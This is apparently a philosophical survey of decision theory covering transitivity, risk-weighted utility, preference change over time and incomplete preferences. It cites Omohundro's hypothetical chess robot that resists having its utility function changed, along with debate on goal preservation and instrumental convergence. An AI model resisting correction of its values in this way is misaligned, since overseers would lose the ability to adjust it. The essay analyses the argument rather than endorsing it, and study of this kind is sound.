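Another defence of transitivity is that it is part of what "preference" means. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which we always interpret as transitive. As Veit recounts in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (2024), the economist Paul Anand answered with the example of a low-ranked sports team that has just the right players to beat the champions. Veit thinks there is no single true theory of rationality, and that whether to assume transitivity depends on the purpose of the model. That may be right for economists predicting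 what people buy, but it is less helpful to the professor, who wants to know whether he should reconsider his preferences.

John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so anyone who prefers what they judge better must have transitive preferences. Larry Temkin disagrees, because different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed might matter most when comparing one pair of cars, safety when comparing another and beauty when comparing a third. Broome would reply that the value of a fully described car can't depend on which car it is compared with. The money pump argument has the advantage of not depending on who is right.

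Gustafsson thinks that similar arguments support completeness and independence, and that something close to one supports continuity.

### Buchak's alternative

Independence also has critics, who say that people can violate it and still take the means to their ends as well as anyone. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares Alice and Bob, who both prefer $50 to a coin toss between nothing and $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. In expected utility theory, we have to explain both preferences by assuming that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. This is true of Alice but seems to misdescribe Bob.

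Constructivists may not mind, since they don't claim to measure what Bob feels. But some common patterns of preference don't fit any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and then between these two options:

- $1 million for certain.
- An 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

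Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the first preference requires that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). The second requires that u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) and so contradicts the first.

One could call these people irrational, or count the disappointment of missing a guaranteed million as part of the outcome. Buchak thinks instead that expected utility theorists have overlooked part of how people choose means to their ends. Besides judging how much they value each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it, people must decide how much they will risk a safe outcome for the chance of a better one. Two people with the same desires and beliefs may decide this differently.

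Buchak represents this attitude by a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, which has probability p, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

We start with the worst that can happen and add the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of p. If there are more outcomes, we rank them from worst to best and do the same for each step up:

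REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose Bob's utility for money equals the number of dollars and r(p) = p². The coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth 0 + 0.5² × (100 − 0) = 25 to him, so he would rather have $30 for certain. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would value the toss at 50.

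The same risk function can account for Allais's results. If $5 million is worth 2 and $1 million is worth 1, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than the 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 for an 11% chance of $1 million. The certain million is worth 1, more than the 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 for the risky alternative.

Bob thinks heads and tails are equally likely whichever of them would pay him, so he isn't being pessimistic. He just gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse side of the coin. An extra $10 on the worse side therefore makes up for losing $30 on the better side, but an extra $10 on the better side wouldn't make up for losing $30 on the worse side. Buchak compares this to thinking it acceptable to take more from the rich in order to give less to the poor, but not the reverse. Her axioms require people to evaluate such trades consistently only across gambles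 that put the possible events in the same order from worst to best. She proves that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, only one probability function and one risk function fit them, and the utility function is fixed except for the choice of scale. If consistency requires only these axioms, someone can have consistent preferences and a utility function without maximising its average.

In some respects, Bob is clearly taking good means to his ends. As Easwaran explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), Buchak thinks means-end reasoning requires that every improvement in a possible outcome count in favour of a gamble, but not that it count in proportion to its probability. With r(p) = p², Bob will never prefer a gamble that gives him a lower chance of reaching every level of utility than the alternative does.

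The trouble starts when he has to make several choices in a row. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, discusses two ways of exploiting people who violate the sure-thing principle. We can adapt them to Allais's case. With 100 tickets, the safe option pays $1 million on every ticket, while the risky option pays $1 million on 89, $5 million on ten and nothing on one. Even if we add $100 to what the risky option pays on each of the 89 tickets, someone with the utilities and risk function above still chooses the certain million.

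Now a bookie reveals whether the winning ticket is among the 89 or the 11, and offers a switch to the risky option for $50. If it is among the 89, switching gains $50. If it is among the 11, the risky option is worth about (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, while the million is worth 1. The person pays to switch either way, and could have chosen the risky option for free at the start.

Someone who foresaw this might pay $50 not to hear which group the ticket was in. But they would have been $50 richer, whatever ticket came up, if they had refused to pay, listened and kept the million. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that risk-weighted theory can lead people to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world.

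Buchak replies that people should look ahead, so they shouldn't fall for the pay-to-switch scheme. In the other scheme, the better sequence isn't really available, because the person can't choose now what to do after hearing the news. Alternatively, people can make a plan and keep to it, and then neither scheme works.

The professor gave the dean much the same answers. If Gustafsson is right that the professor can blame only his own preferences for being unable to refuse, the same seems true here. And if people may rationally stick to a plan they would now reject, cyclic preferences become easier to defend too. Someone who wants to condemn the professor but not Bob therefore needs a reason for treating them differently. One might be that Bob gets a better worst case, whereas the professor only gets back what he already had. But the person who pays to avoid the news also gets nothing they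 couldn't have had for free with a firmer will.

Richard Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) gives another argument against Buchak, which doesn't involve a series of choices. Pettigrew objects that when people depart from expected utility theory, their preferences no longer match their estimates of how valuable their acts are. In Thoma's account of his reasoning for realists, if utility includes everything a person cares about, it seems sensible to choose the act with the highest estimated utility. The best estimate is the expected value, because for any estimate that weights the outcomes differently, some expected value is closer to the truth whatever happens. Bob's best estimate of the coin toss's value would be 50, yet he would give it up for 30.

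This works only if the value of a gamble as a means has to be an estimate of what it will yield. Easwaran considers that way of thinking about expected utility useful for some purposes but not essential for comparing gambles. Bob can agree that he would average $50 over many tosses and still care about what happens if he loses this one. Buchak maintains that Pettigrew's and Briggs's arguments fail, but concedes that they reveal some drawbacks of risk-weighted theory.

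One of these drawbacks is that large decisions become harder to divide into small ones. Suppose someone likes risk and would accept slightly unfavourable odds both on a bet that it will rain and on a bet that it won't. Taking both bets would guarantee a loss. Buchak answers that this person needn't take both, since a bet against rain is worth something different to someone who has already bet on rain. But people who think like this have to consider what else they already have at stake whenever they judge a bet.

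## Must a rational agent keep the same utility function over time?

Ada prefers medicine to law on Monday and law to medicine on Tuesday, although she has learned nothing new about either. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms on both days. We can represent them by a utility function each day, but not by the same one. The axioms don't forbid this, because they apply only to the preferences a person has at one time.

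Ada can lose money this way. If she starts with a place at law school, she might pay $20 on Monday to swap it for a place at medical school, and another $20 on Tuesday to swap back. But Gustafsson's argument against the professor doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that preferences stay the same during the trades. Two people who shared a bank account could lose the same $40 if one preferred medicine and the other law, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational.

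To call Ada irrational, we need a further principle that connects her preferences on different days. Requiring people to keep their preferences unless they learn something relevant seems too strict, since people's tastes change as they get older without their making any mistake. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks why one person can't have opposite preferences on different days if two people with opposite preferences can be equally rational. We could instead forbid only changes that foreseeably leave people worse off, but then we have to say which of their rankings we are using to judge that.

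### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden rejects all basic principles of this kind. A time slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden thinks the attitudes people ought to have at a given moment never depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times. He also thinks people should treat their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes just like their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

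An apparent counterexample is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence. Frank seems irrational, whereas a roomful of physicists who disagree with each other does not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists presumably have different evidence, but Frank has the same evidence all day and so ought to have the same beliefs all day. We can therefore criticise what he believes at particular moments without needing a rule against changing his mind.

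One of Hedden's arguments concerns a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But to know what the woman in Los Angeles ought to believe, we only need to know what evidence she has now. Hedden concludes that rational requirements shouldn't depend on who is identical to whom.

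That paper is about belief, but Hedden defends the same view of rationality in general in *Reasons without Persons*. The view is much more permissive about preferences than about beliefs, at least if nothing constrains preferences the way evidence constrains beliefs. Ada could then switch between medicine and law every morning without ever being irrational.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, objects that some rational requirements apply to mental processes, which take time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, answers that such requirements, if they exist, may derive from more basic ones about single moments. Sergio Tenenbaum, whom Andreou (2023) quotes, goes further than Podgorski and thinks someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it.

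### Going to the party

Many changes of preference are temporary and predictable. Suppose a friend invites Ada to a party. She would like to go and stop after one drink, but she knows that once she has had one, she will want to keep drinking. By the next morning she will have her old preferences back. Her utilities are:

| Outcome | Before | At the party | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and stop after one drink | 10 | 8 | 10 |
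| Stay home | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Go and drink on | 6 | 10 | 6 |

This isn't weakness of will in the traditional sense, because if Ada drinks on, she does what she thinks best at that moment. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a situation:

- A naive chooser picks the plan she now likes best and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. Ada goes to the party, intending to have one drink. Once there, she compares 10 with 8 and drinks on. In the morning she rates the evening at 6.
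- A sophisticated chooser works backwards. Ada foresees that she would drink on, so going to the party is worth only 6 to her now. Staying home is worth 8, and she stays home.
- A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it. Ada goes, has one drink and stops, although by then she would rather continue. In the morning she rates the evening at 10.

The sophisticated choice is a little strange, because Ada prefers, before, during and after the party, having one drink to staying home. She gives up the party to avoid a choice that she could simply not make.

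But resoluteness has a drawback too. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares the three kinds of chooser using three plausible conditions on planning proposed by Edward McClennen. The first is that a plan people accept at the start should remain acceptable while they carry it out. The naive Ada violates this. The second is that people should aim for the same outcome whether they make their choices one at a time or all at once. The sophisticated Ada violates this, because she would choose one drink if she could settle the whole evening in advance. The third, separability, is that people should treat their remaining options as if they were facing them for the first time. The resolute Ada violates this, because without her earlier plan she would keep drinking. People with stable preferences can meet all three conditions, but Ada has to give up at least one.

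### Plans and resolutions

In his early work, as Thoma explains, Michael Bratman judges habits of reconsidering plans by how well they serve people's long-term prospects of getting what they want. He doesn't think this is enough to explain why Ada should resist temptation, though Richard Holton has extended the idea to such cases. Bratman appeals instead to the fact that Ada can foresee that she will regret it if she keeps drinking and be glad if she stops. In later work, he argues that this matters to people who aim to govern their own lives over time. If Ada has that aim, she has a reason to stop that her ranking of the evening's outcomes may not reflect. If she doesn't, it is less clear what reason Bratman can give her.

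David Gauthier's defence of resolutions comes from his work on cooperation. He argues for "constrained maximisation", a disposition to cooperate with people who will do the same, even when one could gain more by cheating them. One of his examples is Hume's story of two farmers, one of whose crops ripens earlier. Both would do better by helping each other than by working alone. But once the first farmer has had help, he would do even better by not returning it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so they each harvest alone. If the first farmer were someone who keeps his word, and his neighbour knew it, both would gain.

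Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their results, and single acts by whether the best way of deliberating recommends them. He proposes that people carry out a resolution if doing so will leave them better off than if they had never made it. At the party, Ada rates one drink at 8. Without the resolution she would have stayed home, which she rates at 4, so on his proposal she should stop after one drink.

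McClennen likewise recommends resoluteness when every time slice likes its outcome at least as much as the sophisticated outcome, and some like it more. Having one drink meets this condition because it has a higher utility than staying home both before and after the party (10 to 8) and during it (8 to 4). McClennen compares this kind of resoluteness to cooperation between people.

### Does success show that a policy is rational?

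Both arguments rely on the idea that a policy is rational if it makes people do better by their own standards. The farmers always prefer helping each other to working alone, so we can use that preference to compare policies. But Ada's standards change. At the party, she prefers the policy of going and continuing to drink, which yields 10, to resoluteness, which yields only 8. As Thoma points out, we can't ask which policy is best by Ada's standards without saying at what time.

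Gauthier has tried to avoid this problem by noting that even while Ada is at the party, she may want to stop after one drink at future parties. She would then much prefer a policy of always resisting a second drink to one of always giving in. Thoma replies that Ada would prefer a third policy to both, resisting at every party except this one. To rule out such exceptions, Ada would need a desire to treat similar cases alike, which she may not have.

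Thoma also doubts McClennen's comparison with cooperation. If Ada's time slices are like separate people, the one at the party never agreed to anything. She resembles a farmer who comes back from a break to find his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. Returning the favour might be nice, but a farmer who doesn't care about being nice isn't irrational if he refuses. If the time slices are instead stages of one person, Ada's new preferences have replaced the old ones. A farmer has no reason to insist on helping a neighbour who now prefers to work alone.

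Thoma thinks we can often defend resisting temptation in a simpler way. People usually form preferences between whole outcomes by weighing many features, and Thoma (2024) argues in *Preferences* that they can weigh them wrongly. Ada may care as much as ever about being able to revise tomorrow, but fail to give it due weight when someone offers her another glass. Her preference to keep drinking then doesn't reflect what she cares about, and stopping would serve her ends better. This seems a good account of many real temptations, but it doesn't apply if Ada really cares less about tomorrow while she is at the party.

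David Velleman raises a more general objection to using success as a test. He argues that we discover which way of choosing is correct, rather than choosing one for its benefits. Choosing one for its benefits would already require a standard of rational choice, which is what we were trying to justify. Verbeek illustrates the disagreement with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A millionaire will pay someone $1 million for planning today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make them ill for a day or two. A sophisticated chooser can't form the plan, because by tomorrow there will be no reason to drink, but a resolute chooser can, and gets the money. It isn't obvious that this shows resoluteness is rational, just as a reward for believing something doesn't show that the belief is justified.

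Gauthier denies that belief and action are alike in this respect. Someone may recognise that an ill-supported belief would make their life go better, as believing everything the party said might have done in Stalin's Russia. But he thinks nobody can recognise, when they act, both that an act will make their life go better and that procedures aimed at success advise against it. Verbeek replies that Gauthier should compare success in action with truth in belief, and that nobody can knowingly reach the truth by ignoring procedures aimed at truth either. He concludes that a rational way of planning may fail and an irrational one may succeed, though people shouldn't follow a plan they believe will fail. Success therefore still matters in judging a policy, but less than Gauthier and McClennen think.

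### Why agents usually protect their values

Even if rationality doesn't require people to keep their values, their present values usually give them a reason to. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards it only for winning chess games against good players. Someone wants to change the function so that the robot also plays draughts. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games of chess without the change, but 600 games of chess and 500 of draughts with it. Changing would score 1,100 under the new function, and staying the same would score 1,000. But the robot decides with its present function, under which changing would score only 600 and staying the same would score 1,000. Omohundro therefore expects it to resist.

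The robot keeps its utility function as a means to winning at chess, much as it might keep its battery charged. It wouldn't violate any of the axioms if it woke up one day with a different function. The argument also assumes that the robot evaluates the future by its present values. We can write Vₜ for an agent's values at time t, V₀ for its values now, and sₜ for the state of the world at t. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of a paper on goal preservation contrasts agents that maximise the expected value of

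V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

with agents that maximise the expected value of

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + ….

An agent of the first kind has reason to protect its present values. An agent of the second kind wants to satisfy whatever values it has at each time, so it might welcome values that are very easy to satisfy.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that giving it up is instrumentally irrational. They argue that while the agent has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and once it has given the goal up, it no longer needs to take the means to it.

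A critic in the discussion replied with a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. If she decides not to press it, the critic thinks she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and is refusing a necessary means to it.

Both sides seem partly right. If Marian keeps the goal on the first day but doesn't intend to press the button, she is means-end incoherent, as Ada was about registering. But on the wide reading, she could also become coherent that day by deciding she no longer cares about the wall.

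### Changing a preference in order to satisfy it

Sometimes it is even rational for an agent to change its values, because it expects to achieve more of what it now wants by changing them than by keeping them. Omohundro mentions a very poor system that accepts payment to promote an advertiser's products, and defeated military systems that give up some of their goals rather than be destroyed.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, considers a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm and whose enemy will attack unless it expects retaliation. Retaliating after an attack would only cause more harm, so the country wouldn't do it, and the enemy knows this. MacIntosh argues that the country should therefore come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. It would then retaliate if attacked, so the enemy probably won't attack.

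MacIntosh supposes that a country's retaliation would cause 50 harms, so the value of refraining is 50. Preferring to retaliate has a 99% chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1% chance of leading to 100, so its expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98. On these numbers, a country averse to harm should give up part of that aversion. Gauthier would instead let the country keep its old preferences and say that retaliating is rational because it follows from a disposition that was rational to adopt. MacIntosh thinks a rational act must always serve the agent's preferences at the time, so he has the country change its preferences.

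MacIntosh denies that the country should drop the new preference once deterrence has failed. Although it had an instrumental reason to acquire the preference, it now wants retaliation as an end and no longer has the old ranking that would give it a reason to stop. He does allow a narrower preference, for retaliating only against enemies who could have been deterred. With that preference, the country needn't retaliate if it learns that the enemy would have attacked whatever the country preferred.

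Another objection is that changing one's basic preferences for the sake of the benefits is like believing something for money. MacIntosh replies that beliefs have to be based on evidence, whereas a change in basic preferences violates no comparable standard. People who think that our values should depend on what is worth valuing won't accept this reply. But if we accept it, an agent that cares only about its present ends may sometimes have to stop caring about them.

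### Choosing for a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. The young man's values support this arrangement, just as the robot's values support playing only chess. But if he does ask her to revoke the document when he is older, his values at that point will support revoking it just as clearly. It is hard to see how his wife could use a requirement of consistency to decide which of the two to listen to.

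L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that even a person's present values may not clearly settle. People who have never had a child may not know what it would be like for them, or what they would care about afterwards. Paul argues that they therefore can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and assigning it a value. She suggests they might decide by asking whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be.

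Thoma objects that Paul expects people to choose well as judged by their future attitudes, whereas instrumental rationality concerns the ends they have when they decide. Someone who loves seeing her friends might predict that as a parent she would see them less and no longer mind. The prospect of no longer minding might give her another reason not to have a child. This is a good answer to Paul when people can foresee how they will change. When they can't, they may have to rely on what other parents tell them, and Paul doubts that such reports can tell them enough about their own case.

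Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value. A student might take a music class because she wants to love classical music, though she doesn't yet hear much in it. If she only wanted the credit, she could do less work. Callard thinks the student acts partly for the sake of a value she doesn't fully grasp, and that she knows her present reasons are inadequate. We could say she already has the end of becoming someone who loves music and is taking the means to it. Callard would reply that this leaves out why she wants to become such a person, which she can't yet fully explain.

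Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In a simple version of Ada's case, we can give her utilities at the party a weight of w and her utilities before it a weight of 1 − w. One drink is then worth 10(1 − w) + 8w, or 10 − 2w, and drinking on is worth 6(1 − w) + 10w, or 6 + 4w. So one drink is better than drinking on if w is less than two-thirds. Staying home is worth 8 − 4w, which is always less than the value of one drink.

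This gives Ada a way to compromise between her selves, but it would be hard to defend as a requirement of instrumental rationality. Thoma similarly objects to McClennen that people may not care about satisfying preferences they no longer have or don't have yet. The result also depends on how we measure utility. If we double all of Ada's utilities at the party, they still represent the same preferences, but now one drink is better only if w is less than a half. To choose between the two scales, we would have to know how strongly Ada desires things at the party compared with before, and her preferences at each time don't determine that.

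## Does rationality require a complete ranking of outcomes?

Ada's preferences may change, but so far she has always had a preference, whereas people often don't. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley describes someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either. This person has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer one if we add an eleventh bill to it, but the person choosing between the egg and the album may still have no preference if we add a dollar to the egg.

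Completeness, the first of the four axioms behind expected utility, forbids gaps in a ranking of outcomes. We can't fill a gap between two options by giving them the same utility, as an example in John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* shows. Suppose someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, although this person prefers pepperoni.

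### A money pump for gaps

One argument for completeness is another money pump. Suppose Ada has won a week in Rome and doesn't rank it against a week in the mountains. She still wouldn't rank them if either one cost her $20 or $40. A salesman offers to swap Rome for the mountains. She doesn't prefer Rome, so she may accept. He then offers her Rome back for the mountains and $20. She doesn't prefer the mountains to Rome with $20 less, so she may accept again. She has paid $20 for the holiday she started with. Thornley traces this scheme to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

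The professor's preferences forced him to pay the dean, but Ada could refuse either swap without going against her preferences. The salesman also runs a risk, because she might keep the mountains, and then he would merely have exchanged one holiday for another. Gustafsson therefore describes a longer scheme. In terms of the holidays, Ada knows from the start that the salesman will make up to four offers and leave as soon as she accepts one:

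1. She keeps Rome and pays $20.
2. She keeps Rome and pays $40.
3. She swaps Rome for the mountains and pays nothing.
4. She swaps Rome for the mountains and pays $20.

She could keep Rome for free by refusing all four offers, but she reasons backwards from the last one. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she doesn't rank Rome against the mountains with $20 less. Accepting the third offer gets her the mountains for free. Refusing it could leave her with the mountains and $20 less, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the mountains for free, so she would accept. The second offer is then a choice between Rome with $40 less and the mountains, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with Rome and $40 less, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to Rome with $20 less. So she accepts the first offer and pays the $20.

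Unlike the argument against the professor, this one relies on a principle of caution. The principle is that people shouldn't choose an option that might leave them worse off than the alternative and can't leave them with anything they like better.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley replies that Ada can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has refused a free swap, she won't pay $20 for the same swap, so refusing the third offer can only leave her with Rome. If she has refused to pay $20, she won't pay $40. She can therefore turn down the first offer without risk of paying later.

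The professor could also have protected himself by sticking to a plan, but he would have had to turn down a contract he preferred. Thornley argues that Ada's rule never requires her to do this, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming. Suppose she has turned down P and can now have Q or R. Q is worse than P, so the rule requires her to take R. This would go against her preferences only if R were worse than Q. But R would then also be worse than P, by transitivity, and she wouldn't have turned down P knowing that she could only get something worse.

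Gustafsson agrees that a rule like this would block his argument if rationality required people to follow it, but he denies that it does. At the fourth offer, Ada can no longer have the mountains for free, so that lost chance is a sunk cost. She doesn't prefer Rome to the mountains with $20 less, and taking the mountains doesn't seem irrational. If she takes them, her mistake was refusing the third offer, which she can't undo.

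This seems right about the fourth offer, but it may not save the argument. Suppose Ada always follows the rule and knows that she does. Rationality may not require her to keep Rome at the fourth offer, but she can be confident that she will, so it isn't clear why she should be cautious at the third. Gustafsson replies that her confidence makes no difference. If she did take the mountains in the end, refusing the third offer would have been irrational, and whether it was irrational can't depend on what she does afterwards. But he accepts that it can depend on what she expects to do. If she has every reason to expect she will keep Rome, refusing the third offer seems no more reckless than any other choice that relies on her good habits.

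Thornley is also asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, while Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires. For Thornley's question, it matters only that such agents could follow the rule and would have good reason to. The dispute affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, though his argument against the professor's cycle does not.

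Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. He proposes a weaker condition that forbids any cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. People who meet this condition could always fill the gaps in their preferences to get a complete and transitive ranking, but they don't have to. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) builds on Bradley's work and proves that agents with such preferences can avoid every sure loss, even under uncertainty, if they choose only plans they find acceptable and reject any that is worse than a plan they had before.

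One might worry that such an agent's choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, until it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but only because it has picked a plan. It still doesn't prefer hay to water. When agents meet unforeseen options, their earlier choices can restrict their later ones, but Petersen proves a limit on this restriction.

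A reader in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts just like an agent whose complete preferences favour that plan. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if given the same options again. Someone who chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar may choose the egg and the dollar next time, so we can't infer that they prefer the album. We could find a utility function that fits everything the agent does on one occasion, but it might not predict what the agent does on the next.

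### Preferences made up on the spot

Nobody has compared every pair of possible outcomes, but Gustafsson doesn't think completeness requires this. On his view, people prefer one thing to another if they would rank it higher when comparing the two. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any pair of numbers without having every sum stored.

Since the late 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and many others after them, have found that the preferences people express often depend on how an experimenter asks for them. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment by Gregory Fischer and colleagues (1999), who asked college students to imagine job offers that differed only in salary and vacation. The students first chose between $31,500 with 15 days of vacation and $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary.

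After some distractions, the students saw the first job again, next to a job with 5 days of vacation and no stated salary. They had to name the salary that would make the two jobs equally attractive. Most named more than $36,500. If a student said $38,000, for example, then a job with 5 days of vacation that paid only $36,500 must be worse than the first job, although she had just chosen it.

This inference assumes that the students wouldn't prefer a job that was worse in one respect and better in none. Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer tested that assumption in 2004 and found that violations of it couldn't explain the reversals. According to Kim, researchers have replicated preference reversals in many settings, including laboratories and real betting. In one published interview, a subject recognised that her preferences were inconsistent but refused to change them. The reversals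 clearly disappear in one situation, when people start losing money because experimenters put them through a money pump.

Researchers have also tried to measure the preferences of language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes, with each pair shown in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility with some random variation around it. The statistical model fitted the choices of larger language models better, and for the largest the chance of finding a preference cycle fell below 1%. They calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the language models had to pick one outcome from every pair, so one that didn't rank the egg and the album at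 all would look much like one that was indifferent between them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences language models express can change a great deal with the format of the question, as the students' preferences did.

### How far does consistency reach?

Kim thinks the experiment points to a deeper problem than irrationality among most of the students. If people construct many of their preferences when they need them, a theory of rationality should cover how they construct them as well as whether they fit together. The evidence also undermines a common reason for expecting someone's preferences to fit together across decisions, which is that they all express the same standing beliefs and desires.

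There is still a case for requiring a complete ranking. Suppose Steve prefers seafood to steak when he plans his vacation, but steak to seafood when he chooses where to have lunch. If all his decisions are parts of one large decision about how to live, he ought to evaluate food the same way in both. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments support the same conclusion, since he doesn't think it matters how unlikely anyone is to face a money pump.

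Kim objects that nobody could meet such a demand. Any outcome might matter to some decision, since even owning a donkey in a blue hat could be a lottery prize. To be ready for every decision, people would have to evaluate outcomes specified completely, down to the position of every particle, and such outcomes are too complex for anyone to grasp. Kim compares this to asking people to rank alarms that only dogs can hear by how startling they are, and insisting that the ranking be transitive. Restricting the demand to relevant outcomes doesn't help much, because nearly anything could be relevant to how someone spends a weekend, and even a single chess move can depend on more possibilities than a player can consider.

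Gustafsson's calculator suggests the reply that people don't need to have the whole ranking in mind, only a method that would produce any part of it. But Kim points out that people can't evaluate a complicated outcome just by evaluating its features one at a time, because their values interact. Someone may have ranked jobs by salary and by location without deciding how to combine the two rankings. The students' answers suggest that the method people actually use gives different results depending on the question.

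Kim proposes instead that consistency applies within a decision, and that the ranking it requires depends on the goal the person has adopted for that decision. Someone who hasn't trained properly for a marathon may value both finishing and staying healthy. These values alone don't settle whether it is better to finish with a permanent injury or to stop while still in good health. But if the runner decides to do anything short of lasting damage to finish, they should prefer finishing in temporary pain to stopping in good health, and stopping in good health to finishing with a permanent injury.

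This looks too lenient, because people could adopt very narrow goals. Suppose Steve can choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, but someone will flog him if he takes one of them. If his only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them. Kim accepts that Steve's preferences are rational relative to his goal, but says he was irrational to adopt it, because he could have aimed to make money while avoiding pain and done at least as well by his own standards whatever happened. Similarly, a student might have reversed her preferences because she was thinking about her savings when she chose and about travelling when she named a salary. Each answer would then be rational on its own, but together they wouldn't be a sensible strategy for evaluating jobs. Kim calls such people flip-floppers.

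Kim's view still allows us to criticise people for inconsistency between decisions, but it doesn't require everyone to have a single ranking of all conceivable outcomes. This limit seems reasonable, since the student can notice that she is answering two questions about the same jobs, but she can't check her answers against everything else she might ever be asked. The view is somewhat vague about how many decisions a person should consider together, and Kim doubts that rationality always requires people to consider more of them.

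### Tenenbaum's extended theory

Kim still evaluates people by their preferences, at least within each decision. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, he describes spacing out on the subway to work until he reaches his stop. He could have graded a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had a higher expected utility than staring into space, decision theory implies that he fell short of ideal rationality, possibly many times. Yet he got to work as he intended, and it is hard to see what was wrong with how he did it.

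Tenenbaum objects to utility maximisation even as an ideal, because it doesn't fit the ends people have. Decision theorists can say that people with limited time and attention shouldn't try to maximise utility at every moment, but this leaves the ideal in place. He wants to do his job properly, read novels and enjoy some mindless entertainment. These ends are indeterminate, because they don't specify exactly how much of each is enough, or whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and does it slightly better. He also thinks that a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't dictate what people care about, only how they pursue it, which he calls the Toleration Constraint. A theory that required him to have a precise exchange rate between novels and work would violate it.

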